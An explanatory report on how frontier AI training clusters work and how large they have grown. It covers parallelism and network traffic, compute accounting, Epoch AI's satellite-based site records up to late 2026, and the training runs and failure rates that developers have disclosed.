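# Frontier AI training clusters: how large they have grown, why the chips are kept together, and where AI compute comes from

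## How thousands of chips train one model

A frontier AI training cluster is a large group of specialized chips that train a single AI model together over a fast network. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and NVIDIA designs most of those. A data center campus, or site, may hold one or more clusters, and the largest sites now draw about a gigawatt of power. Training a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, takes weeks or months on such a cluster. Throughout that time the chips pass data to one another, in some cases every millisecond or two, which is the main technical reason for keeping them close together.

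A language model consists of a long list of numbers, its parameters, arranged in a stack of layers. Training adjusts the parameters until the model predicts text well. One chip has too little memory to train a large model. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the network traffic of training, calculates that 100 billion parameters fill 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, and that training often needs four to ten times as much space as the parameters alone. NVIDIA's current generation of GPU, Rubin, has at most 288 gigabytes. One chip is also too slow. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) estimates that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, would take about 288 years on a single V100 GPU and 34 days on 1,024 of the newer A100 GPUs.

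### One training step

A model learns by predicting each token (a word or fragment of a word) in its training text from the tokens before it. In each training step, software divides a batch of text among the chips. Each chip runs its share through the model's layers (the forward pass) and measures how far the predictions missed the real text. It then works back through the layers (the backward pass) to compute a gradient, which is a list of adjustments, one per parameter, that would reduce the error on that share. The chips combine their gradients, and each chip applies the combined adjustment to its own copy of the parameters, so the copies stay identical.

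Avesani and colleagues follow a small model of 128 million parameters through this process on eight GPUs. The batch holds 524,288 tokens, so each GPU handles 65,536 of them. The gradient has one entry per parameter and takes up 256 megabytes. Larger models use larger batches. A GPT-3 batch held about 3.2 million tokens, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of 671 billion parameters, reached 63 million, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. Beyond the critical batch size, however, adding data to each step yields sharply diminishing returns. Once a run has reached that size, extra chips only reduce each chip's share of the batch, so the chips must exchange gradients after less computation.

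The operation that combines the gradients is the all-reduce: it adds up the lists from all the chips and gives every chip the total. If each of *p* chips simply sent its whole list of *M* bytes to all the others, each would send (*p* − 1) × *M* bytes, or 1.8 gigabytes per step in the eight-GPU example. A common alternative arranges the chips in a ring and cuts the list into *p* pieces. Each chip passes a piece to its neighbor, which adds its own values and passes the piece on. After *p* − 1 rounds every chip holds one finished piece, and a second lap distributes the finished pieces to everyone. Each chip now sends

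2 × (*p* − 1)/*p* × *M* bytes,

which is 448 megabytes in the example and stays below 2*M* however many chips join. The ring has a cost of its own. The number of rounds grows with the number of chips, and every round adds a small delay, so for short messages engineers often prefer a tree-shaped pattern that needs only about 2 log₂ *p* rounds. NVIDIA has also moved part of the addition into the network switches of its newest racks, which by its account can cut all-reduce traffic by up to half.

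No chip can begin the next step until the total has arrived, so a single slow machine or congested link can hold up the whole cluster.

### Data, pipeline and tensor parallelism

Splitting the batch this way is called data parallelism. In its basic form, every chip must hold the entire model. Large models don't fit on one chip, so developers split the model across chips as well.

Pipeline parallelism divides the model by groups of layers. One chip holds the first few layers, the next chip holds the next few, and each passes its intermediate results (the activations) down the line. Only neighboring chips exchange data. In the tutorial's example, about 50 megabytes cross each boundary on the forward pass and another 50 megabytes return on the backward pass. The drawback is that the last chip sits idle until the first results reach it. Developers reduce the waiting by splitting the batch into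 *m* microbatches and feeding them in one after another. With *p* chips in the line, the idle time is (*p* − 1)/*m* of the ideal computing time, or about 22% for 8 chips and 32 microbatches.

Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across chips. Each chip holds a slice of every large matrix in a layer and computes a partial result, and the chips must add these results together before the calculation can continue. In the standard scheme, each layer needs two all-reduces on the forward pass and two on the backward pass. Avesani and colleagues again put the message at 50 megabytes, but here an all-reduce is needed every 1.5 milliseconds on the forward pass and every 3 milliseconds on the backward pass. With 12 layers, that makes 48 all-reduces for each portion of data, whereas data parallelism needs one for the whole step.

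Tensor parallelism needs a much faster connection than data parallelism. By the ring formula, each GPU in the tensor-parallel example sends 88 megabytes every 1.5 milliseconds, or about 470 gigabits per second. Under data parallelism, the same GPU sends 448 megabytes after roughly 0.6 seconds of computation, or about 6 gigabits per second. Latency, the time a signal takes to arrive, matters just as much. A one-millisecond delay once per step is trivial, but the same delay at every tensor-parallel exchange would add more than half to the forward time.

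Narayanan and colleagues generalized the comparison. For *b* sequences of *s* tokens and a layer width of *h*, a pipeline boundary carries *bsh* numbers in each direction. Tensor parallelism over *t* chips makes each chip send 8*bsh*(*t* − 1)/*t* numbers for every layer it works on, or 7*bsh* when *t* is 8. They recommended using tensor parallelism only within a server, pipeline parallelism across enough servers to fit the model, and data parallelism to scale further. Their largest test ran a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs, with 8 GPUs in each tensor group, 64 tensor groups in each pipeline, and 6 copies of the pipeline.

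Developers still follow much the same order at far larger scale. In *ScaleAcross Explorer*, Li, Golden and colleagues (2026) describe how Meta trains on more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings. Tensor parallelism stays within one zone of a building, pipelines run between zones, and only data parallelism crosses between buildings. Data parallelism tolerates the longer links because most of its traffic can overlap with computation. Once the backward pass has finished with a layer, the chips can send that layer's gradient while they work on the next. But many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which holds many alternative sub-networks and runs only a few of them on each token. Such a model has many parameters, and so a lot of gradient to send, for the amount of computing it does. Li and colleagues found that as the number of experts grows, it becomes better to run the pipeline,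 rather than data parallelism, across the long links.

### From the rack to the home connection

The fastest links are inside the rack. In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack, which NVIDIA describes as in full production, 72 GPUs share a switching system, and software can treat the rack as one very large chip. Each GPU has 3.6 terabytes per second counting both directions, so it can send 1.8 terabytes, or 14.4 terabits, per second. Between racks, each GPU has 1.6 terabits per second, a ninth as much. The previous generation had half that. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) gives 800 gigabits per second for the company's site near Atlanta. Microsoft built that data center on two floors so that it could stack racks above one another and shorten the cables.

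The speed of links between sites varies widely with what the owner has paid for. Deaton's *Building Hyperscale Infrastructure for AI Research* reports a dedicated connection of 57.6 terabits per second between two data centers 300 km apart, among the highest-capacity links of its kind. Home connections are much slower, with a median upload speed on US fixed lines of 68 megabits per second in early 2026, according to measurements by the testing company Ookla in IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*.

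The table lists these speeds in the same unit, along with the time each link would take to send 20 gigabytes. That is the size of the gradient for a 10-billion-parameter model at two bytes per entry.

| Connection | Gigabits per second | Capacity serves | Time to send 20 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a rack | 14,400 | one GPU | 0.01 seconds |
| Between racks | 1,600 | one GPU | 0.1 seconds |
| Between sites | 57,600 | all chips at both sites | 0.003 seconds |
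| Home internet, upload | 0.068 | one household | 39 minutes |

The link between sites looks fastest only because its listed speed is a total shared by many chips. If 100,000 chips at one end used it at once, each would have about 0.6 gigabits per second. Data parallelism can make good use of such a link, since the chips at each site can add up their gradients locally and send one combined list. More bandwidth would not make the link suitable for tensor parallelism, because signals take too long to arrive. According to NVIDIA's material on long-distance networks, light in optical fiber takes 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer, so a signal takes 1.5 milliseconds to cover 300 km. That is as long as the entire interval between tensor-parallel exchanges in the small example above.

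### How to count training compute

The usual measure of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, or FLOP. A simple rule gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 comes from the forward and backward passes. On the forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2 operations. The backward pass takes about twice as many, which adds 4. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters that are active on a given token count. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens, which needs 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP.

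How long that takes depends on how fast the chips are and how much of that speed the run can use. Because chip models differ, analysts often state a site's capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak speed of one NVIDIA H100, a GPU from 2022. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin has 446,000 H100-equivalents of capacity and 369 megawatts of IT power, which is the electricity for computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overhead.

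No run reaches peak speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. The share of peak speed that goes into useful training computation is called model FLOP utilization (MFU). Narayanan and colleagues reported 52% for their trillion-parameter test, but they counted a second forward pass that their software ran to save memory. Without that repeat, which reduces the count from 8 operations per parameter per token to 6, the figure is about 39%. Epoch AI assumes 30% in its estimates, which puts the Atlanta site at about 3 × 10²⁰ useful operations per second at the end of 2025. At that rate, the 10-billion-parameter example would take 200 seconds, although limits on batch size would prevent such a small job from being spread over so many chips. Epoch AI has also sketched a far larger run, with 4 trillion active parameters and 2,000 trillion tokens, which would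 require about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP and occupy the same site for roughly five years.

The rule applies most directly to pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a huge body of existing text. Reinforcement learning usually follows. In this stage, the model makes many attempts at a task, and a program or another model scores them. Training then makes the better attempts more likely. Inference means running a model to produce output, either for customers or to generate the attempts for reinforcement learning.

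### Four ways to arrange the chips

The simplest arrangement is a single site, where one operator controls every machine and cable. If one location cannot provide enough power or space, an operator can use multi-site training, which spreads a single run over several data centers joined by private or leased fiber. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the company's Fairwater data centers as "a network of sites supporting that one job."

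In internet training, the machines belong to different people or companies and communicate over ordinary connections instead of dedicated fiber, which are far too slow for exchanging a large model's gradients at every step. Epoch AI calculates that plain data parallelism would take about 5,000 years to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 over 60-megabit links. Internet projects therefore rely on low-communication methods, in which groups of chips train separately for many steps and then merge their changes. They also have to cope with machines that run at different speeds and come and go, and with participants who may be dishonest. In whitelisted internet training, the organizers approve each participant beforehand, which makes dishonesty much easier to guard against. Permissionless training can in principle draw on the largest pool of chips because it admits anyone with suitable hardware, but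 the system has to check the participants' contributions.

An operator with a single site has the best links but is limited to what one location can hold. An open network avoids that limit, but its links are the worst. Which of the four arrangements can supply the compute for the largest models?

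## Public records of the largest AI sites

A single site is the easiest of the four arrangements to measure from outside. Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, and the cooling equipment at a large AI site is usually outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. The latest version of Epoch AI's public database covers 99 sites, most of them in the United States, with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. The database counts buildings as one site if they are close together, generally less than 10 km apart, and have the same chip owner or operator, even if they don't share a network.

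### From cooling equipment to computing capacity

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers build each record. They find candidate sites through news reports, company announcements and older databases, and sometimes by accident. While looking for a Meta data center in New Albany, Ohio, they came across one of Amazon's and one of Microsoft's. In satellite images, they distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory by its combination of large cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Most backup generators burn diesel and pollute the air, so the owner normally needs an air-quality permit. The permit application often gives the number and size of the generators, and sometimes includes blueprints.

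The estimate of power usually comes from the cooling units. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products. From the type of unit, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans, the model predicts how much heat the unit can remove. Then

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead term accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. Researchers counted seven cooling towers on one building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From this, the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document for the building lists the towers' water flow, which converts to about 212 MW.

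In Epoch AI's other checks, the model's predictions fell between 77% and 118% of the reference value, and the researchers had tuned the model on the same data. They expect 80% of their IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 1,000 MW probably has between 700 and 1,400 MW. Misidentified equipment can produce much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, and their early estimate was 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size. The model also fails on Amazon's standard data center building, which can house tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside.

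Converting a site's power to H100-equivalents requires knowing which chips it contains. If the company hasn't named them, Epoch AI assumes they are whatever the site's owner was buying about three months earlier. It estimates the number of chips by dividing the site's IT power by the power that each chip accounts for, including its share of the servers and network. It then multiplies that number by the chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic and divides by the H100's peak speed, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, to get H100-equivalents.

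Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), is one of the better-documented sites. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), land clearing began in February 2025, and by September an image showed 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW. A SpaceX securities filing later described the first cluster there as about 110,000 GB200 processors with 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI interpreted this as server power alone and added 14% for other IT equipment, which gives 239 MW. Each chip runs at about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 110,000 of them equal 278,000 H100s. A second cluster with the same number of chips was running by April 2026, and another 220,000 chips brought the site to 946 MW and 1.11 million H100-equivalents in June. The chip counts for all these stages come from the filing, and most of the dates come from images. The cooling equipment visible in June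 could support about 850 MW and the power equipment about 900 MW, which is reasonably close to the 946 MW based on the filing.

A finished building may still be empty, so researchers checked Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia for signs of use: the colored streaks that moving fan blades leave in an image, water vapor above the cooling towers, and parked cars. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) records that in March 2026 one building had vapor above it, while another had none and still had a crane over it. The researchers counted only the first as operational.

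### The earlier cluster dataset

Satellite records of this kind go back only a few years. The main source for the longer history is the dataset in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), compiled almost entirely from text. The researchers searched the web for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", covering 2019 to early 2025 in 12-day windows, and found more than 20,000 websites. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to extract the names and chip counts of any systems mentioned. After removing duplicates, they had about 2,500 possible systems, which they checked by hand. They also added entries from existing lists, including the Top500 ranking of supercomputers. To qualify, a system needed AI chips on one campus and, when it started running, at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI system at that time. The final dataset has 501 systems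 from 2019 onward and 225 older ones.

Owners had reported power figures for only 15% of the systems. For the rest, Pilz and colleagues estimated power demand by multiplying the chips' rated power by 2.03, to allow for the other hardware, and then by a factor for cooling and power conversion. They fitted trend lines to the 57 systems that ranked among the world's top ten when the systems began operating. Performance grew 2.5-fold a year, about equally from more chips and from faster ones. Power demand doubled every year. The largest system in January 2019, the US government's Summit, needed 13 MW, and xAI's Colossus needed about 300 MW in March 2025.

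The dataset relies on what owners chose to publicize, so its coverage is low and uneven. Pilz and colleagues estimated that it covered 10–20% of world capacity, about half of Meta's, and none of Apple's. Epoch AI has since replaced it with the site database.

### Record holders since 2024

The table lists the sites that have set records in Epoch AI's data since August 2024. A dash means the site did not set that record on that date.

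| Date | Site | Record in H100-equivalents | Record in IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 | 237 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | – |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 278 |
| June 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 300,000 | 398 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | – |
| December 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 470,000 | 626 |
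| February 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 490,000 | – |
| March 2026 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 690,000 | 910 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 | – |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 946 |
| By November 6, 2026 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | – | 1,037 |
| Latest update | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 |

The lead among AI sites changes quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), dated November 6, ranked New Carlisle in Indiana first with about 1,037 MW, ahead of Colossus 2 with 946 MW and Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that OpenAI uses, with 824 MW. A later update raised Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW and put it back in first place. Epoch AI's standard rate is $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, two-thirds of it for servers and networking. At that rate, Colossus 2 would have cost about $47 billion at 1,246 MW.

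From the records up to mid-2026, Epoch AI calculated that the largest site's computing capacity had doubled about every 7 months. That is a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, per year. The equivalent trend for power is a doubling every 10 months, or 2^(12/10), about 2.3 per year. Dividing one by the other gives the growth in computing capacity per watt:

3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.4 per year.

Both rates come from very few data points. The power trend has six, and two of those are New Carlisle exceeding its own earlier record. To test the effect of measurement error, Epoch AI randomly shifted the dates and sizes within their error margins and refitted the lines, thousands of times for power. Most of the resulting growth rates were factors of 2.3 to 5.1 per year for computing capacity and 1.5 to 2.9 for power. Newer data have fitted the computing capacity trend well. Extended to the start of December 2026,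 that trend reaches about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, close to the latest figure for Colossus 2. Power has grown slightly more slowly than its trend, from 237 to 1,246 MW in about two and a quarter years, a factor of roughly 2.1 per year.

The 1.4-fold annual gain in computing capacity per watt is close to the 1.34-fold gain that Pilz and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025, but it averages over very different chips. Colossus 1 had about 720 H100-equivalents per megawatt in September 2024, and Colossus 2, which has the same owner, now has about 1,180, a gain of only 1.25-fold per year. The gain would be about 1.7-fold per year if measured from Google's Papillion, at 340 per megawatt. Chip types also explain why rankings by power and by computing capacity differ. New Carlisle has 83% as much IT power as Colossus 2 but only 55% as much computing capacity. Huawei's Horinger has about 480 per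 megawatt, so its 170 MW provide only 81,000 H100-equivalents.

### Planned and operating capacity

Company announcements tend to describe sites at their final size, and often give total facility power, which includes cooling. Epoch AI typically estimates total power at 1.2 times IT power for the big cloud companies and 1.4 times for others. An announced "gigawatt campus" may therefore have 700 to 800 MW for its computers once complete, and far less when it opens.

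Fairwater Wisconsin is the largest planned site in Epoch AI's November ranking, with a projected 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028, about six times the 369 MW estimated for its first phase. New Carlisle follows at 1,925 MW, then Stargate New Mexico at 1,750 MW and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana at 1,632 MW, all in 2028. Colossus 2 is projected to reach 1,531 MW in 2027. OpenAI's US Stargate sites as a whole are projected to grow by an even larger factor, from 0.3 gigawatts in operation in April 2026, all at Abilene, to more than 9 gigawatts in 2029, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

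How reliable are such projections? Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), published in November 2025, named five sites that would probably pass 1 gigawatt of total facility power between January and July 2026. Applying the standard overheads to the later records gives a mixed result:

- New Carlisle passed the mark by March, against a forecast of January.
- Colossus 2 passed it between April and June, against a forecast of February.
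- Abilene, forecast for July, had passed it by early November.
- Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's site near Atlanta, forecast for May and March, are still short of it in the latest figures. Epoch AI had called the Microsoft site a borderline case.

Delays of two or three months are within the margin of error for the dates. The forecast for computing capacity was more accurate. It predicted that Colossus 2 would be the most powerful site of 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and the site has slightly more than that.

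Projections for later dates change more. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 gigawatts for the Wisconsin site by late 2027. The current projection is 2.263 gigawatts by mid-2028. Most of the difference in power may be because the new figure leaves out cooling; with overhead added back, it comes to between 2.7 and 3.2 gigawatts. The change at QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa is harder to explain. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected it to have 3.5 million H100-equivalents by November 2027, which would have made it the largest site in the world, but it is not among the five largest planned sites in the November ranking.

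Growth in power may be about to slow. Of the five future records that Epoch AI projected in September 2026, the two due by early 2027 were roughly on trend, but the three due in 2028 had only about half the power that the trend predicts. A line through the projected records rises by a factor of 1.5 per year, doubling every 20 months. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence, because construction schedules can still change and owners may start or expand other sites. Computing capacity could also keep growing faster than power, as it has so far, if chips continue to become more efficient.

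### Site capacity and the size of training runs

The database leaves out much of the world's AI capacity. In March 2026 it covered about 26%, or 5.2 million H100-equivalents in operation out of an estimated 20.2 million. As Epoch AI added sites, coverage rose to 44% in September, according to its *AI data centers*, and 46% in early December. The December figure has a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%, so the size of the missing part is quite uncertain. Many of the missing sites are probably under 100 MW, since smaller sites are harder to find. The researchers looked for the largest sites first and doubt that they have missed many, although they could have missed a big one outside the United States. The record series is therefore much more reliable than any total drawn from the same data.

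Capacity at a site may serve many purposes, which is a more serious difficulty for working out how the largest models get their compute. Average power consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Several companies may also share a site. Anthropic and Cursor, a maker of coding tools, both use Colossus 2 alongside its owner, and the terms of such arrangements are often secret. Even when one company has a whole site and a network connects all the servers, it may divide them among many jobs.

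Pilz and colleagues compared the largest AI systems with what the largest known training runs had needed. They estimated the performance each run required by dividing its total compute by its length and assuming 40% utilization. Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned systems consistently had about ten times the necessary performance. The comparison leaves out the experiments that precede a final run, which can use a lot of compute, but it suggests that the largest training runs need far less than the full capacity of the largest sites.

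Some new capacity is intended for inference rather than training. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia that is eventually meant to draw about a gigawatt. TechNode (2026) cites people familiar with the plan who say that the chips are for inference and that DeepSeek does not currently intend to train on them. In a forecast written with the electric power research institute EPRI, Epoch AI estimated that AI's power demand was split about equally between training, experiments and inference.

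On one view, the largest training systems will grow more slowly than the sites. Serving customers and running small experiments require many chips, but those chips don't have to work on one job. If these uses account for most of the demand, owners can keep building larger sites without needing to devote a whole site to a single training run. A company planning a much larger run would have good reason to put its chips in one place, so the shortage of enormous sites in the plans for 2028 is some evidence that few such runs are coming.

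Historical data so far give this view little support. Pilz and colleagues found that the system size needed for the largest training runs grew 3.4-fold a year, while the largest company systems grew 3.0-fold, a difference that was not statistically significant. But their data end in early 2025, before most of the sites in the table existed. The forecast with EPRI also goes against this view. It projects that the power of the largest individual run will grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year and reach 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030, though it does not examine in detail whether anyone could supply that much power.

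That forecast is hard to fit into single sites. If the record grew by a factor of 1.5 per year from Fairwater Wisconsin's planned 2,263 MW, the largest site would have about 5 gigawatts of IT power in mid-2030. Only the low end of the forecast would fit, and the run would need most of the site. Training runs could outgrow single sites sooner. Epoch AI calculated in November 2025 that, on past trends, the largest run two years later could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 should have 1.8 million by early 2027, and Google's Goodnight site in Texas was due to reach 2 million in October 2027. Unless another site grows faster than planned, a developer that wants to stay on the trend will have to train across more than one site.

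## What developers have disclosed about their training runs and machines

Site records show how many chips are in one place, but the main evidence for how many were used to train a single model comes from the technical reports that some developers publish with their models. Meta, DeepSeek and the US developer Reflection have disclosed chip counts, network layouts and utilization. Google has disclosed some of this information. Most figures for the largest runs are outside estimates.

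### Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The model uses all of its 405 billion parameters to process every token. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a training run on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs, in servers of eight, with two servers to a rack. A pod of 192 racks held 3,072 GPUs, and the two halves of a pod could exchange data at full speed. Eight pods in the same building made up a cluster of about 24,000 GPUs, but the network between pods had only a seventh of the capacity needed for full speed.

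To fit this layout, Meta used tensor parallelism within each server, a pipeline of 16 stages across servers, and 128 copies of the pipeline for data parallelism. Utilization was 43% on 8,192 GPUs and 41% on 16,384. Meta attributed the drop to keeping the batch at 16 million tokens, which halved each copy's share when the number of GPUs doubled.

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 GPUs, an eighth of the 16,384 H100s Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives V3's training compute as about 250 billion operations per token, against 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. It reports a measured training speed of 273 billion tokens a day. At Meta's reported speed per GPU, its much larger cluster would have processed fewer tokens, about 230 billion a day.

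DeepSeek's GPUs were H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that NVIDIA made to comply with US export rules. Each could send 200 gigabytes per second to the others in its server, compared with 450 for the H100, and 50 gigabytes per second to other servers. DeepSeek therefore trained without tensor parallelism. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it used a 16-stage pipeline and spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers.

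DeepSeek also changed the model to suit the network. Each token goes to eight of a layer's 256 experts, which could be on eight different servers. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers, so a token crosses the slower network no more than four times, and the fast links inside each server distribute it from there. Moving data still occupied up to 20 of the processing units on each GPU during training. Utilization was 39% or 44% of the chip's peak in 16-bit arithmetic, depending on how one counts the model's attention calculations, but DeepSeek did part of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which has a higher peak.

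Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could have connected 16,384 GPUs, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited the deployment to just over 2,000.

### Runs since 2025

The best-documented recent training run produced Beam, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) from Reflection. Beam has 501 billion parameters, with 23.4 billion active on each token. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining on 23.8 trillion tokens, which took 6,144 of NVIDIA's GB300 GPUs 21.9 days. By the rule of 6 operations per active parameter per token, the run needed 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The GPUs averaged 18% of their peak speed, and 77% of the time went into steps that Reflection kept. Calculating from the hardware figures instead gives 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, within 10% of the first estimate.

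The table compares the three runs at their normal speed, without time lost to failures.

| Run | GPUs | Active parameters | Utilization | Useful operations per GPU per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 H100 | 405 billion | 41% | 400 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800 | 37 billion | 39–44% | 385–432 trillion |
| Beam | 6,144 GB300 | 23 billion | 21% | 470 trillion |

Beam's utilization was about half that of Llama 3.1. But Beam's GB300s have more than twice the peak speed of Llama 3.1's H100s, so each GPU still did slightly more useful work. The models are too different for a clean comparison of the chips. Assumed utilization figures can be far off, since Epoch AI's standard 30% would be too low for Llama 3.1 and much too high for Beam.

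Reflection used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks of reinforcement learning, more than twice as many GPU-days as it used for pretraining. Around four-fifths of those GPUs ran the model to generate attempts at tasks, and the rest updated its parameters.

Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 150 times as much as Beam's pretraining. As of September 2026, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run. xAI used its Colossus cluster of about 200,000 GPUs, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026). If each GPU had delivered the 400 trillion operations per second that Meta achieved, a run of that size would have taken about 72 days on the full cluster. The estimate is therefore plausible, although a single job may use only part of a cluster.

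xAI's newer site shows why that matters. Its owner, Elon Musk, said in April 2026 that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. The site also supplies computing to Anthropic, under agreements that involve about 325,000 NVIDIA GPUs. Both facts appear in 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article from early December. Musk had planned to release Grok 5, the model expected from this work, in the first quarter of 2026, and it was still not out. It counts as an announced model, and the site's capacity says little about how many chips its training has used.

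### How often large runs stop

In ordinary synchronous training, one failed GPU can force the whole job to restart. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B. Of these, 47 were planned, and the other 419 occurred on average once every 3.1 hours. Meta traced about 78% of the unplanned interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. GPUs and their memory accounted for 59% of the unplanned interruptions, and network switches and cables for 8%. Automatic systems handled nearly all of the interruptions, and only three needed significant manual work. Useful training took up more than 90% of the time.

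Reflection had 103 recoveries in 20.2 days of pretraining, or one every 4.7 hours. Training typically resumed within 10 minutes, but the GPUs took another 34 minutes to return to 90% of their normal speed. In total, a restart set the run back by about an hour. In 19 cases the job crashed again before it had fully recovered. Goodput for the whole run was 77%, counting only steps that remained in the final model. After Reflection relaunched the job with a set of fixes, goodput over the last fifth of the steps was 92.3%.

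Larger clusters fail more often, though not at a fixed rate per chip. Multiplying the time between failures by the number of GPUs gives about 51,000 GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 and 29,000 for Beam. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, or about 8,000 GPU-hours. Reflection found that the frequency of interruptions depended more on the cluster than on its own training software.

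Even at the best of these rates, a job on 100,000 GPUs, the scale of the newest sites, would stop about every 30 minutes. If each restart took an hour, as Reflection's did, the job would rarely reach full speed. Very large runs therefore need a way to continue without the failed part.

Google built such a system for Gemini 2.5, which it trained on its own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025). When one group of chips failed, the system resumed training on the others in tens of seconds, at about 97% of normal throughput. Previously, training would have paused for ten minutes or more to wait for replacements. The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing. About 4.5% of the computed steps were repeats or rollbacks for debugging, so the figure would be about 89% by Reflection's stricter definition.

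A damaged chip can return a wrong number without stopping the job or producing an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. Google's software immediately repeated any step with suspicious results and compared the outcomes. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats confirmed corruption, or about one in 6,700 of all steps. On earlier runs, finding the faulty machine could take many hours.

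Operators also keep hardware in reserve. Reflection's main job used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack, while the other eight ran less urgent work until a replacement was needed. The operator of a smaller cluster, described in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), trained on 60 servers and held three back. Good management can limit lost time even in long runs. ByteDance reached 97% effective training time over three months on 9,600 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

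Synchronous training also strains the power supply. When Meta's GPUs all paused to save their progress or wait for data, the building's power demand could change instantly by tens of megawatts. Meta called this a continuing challenge for larger runs.

### From servers to racks and pods

Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 were trained on servers of eight GPUs, with fast links inside each server and a much slower network between servers. For Beam, Reflection used NVIDIA's NVL72 design, in which the fast links connect 72 GPUs in one rack. Chipmakers increasingly design and sell these larger units as single machines. The table shows the number of chips in each unit and how fast one chip can send data to others in the unit.

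| Unit | Chips | Gigabytes per second sent by each chip |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H800 server | 8 | 200 |
| NVIDIA H100 server | 8 | 450 |
| NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 rack | 72 | 900 |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin rack | 72 | 1,800 |
| Google TPU v4 pod | 4,096 | 300 |
| Google TPU v5p pod | 8,960 | 600 |
| Google Ironwood pod | 9,216 | 600 |

A GB300 can send only 50 gigabytes per second to other racks in Reflection's cluster, an eighteenth of its speed within the rack.

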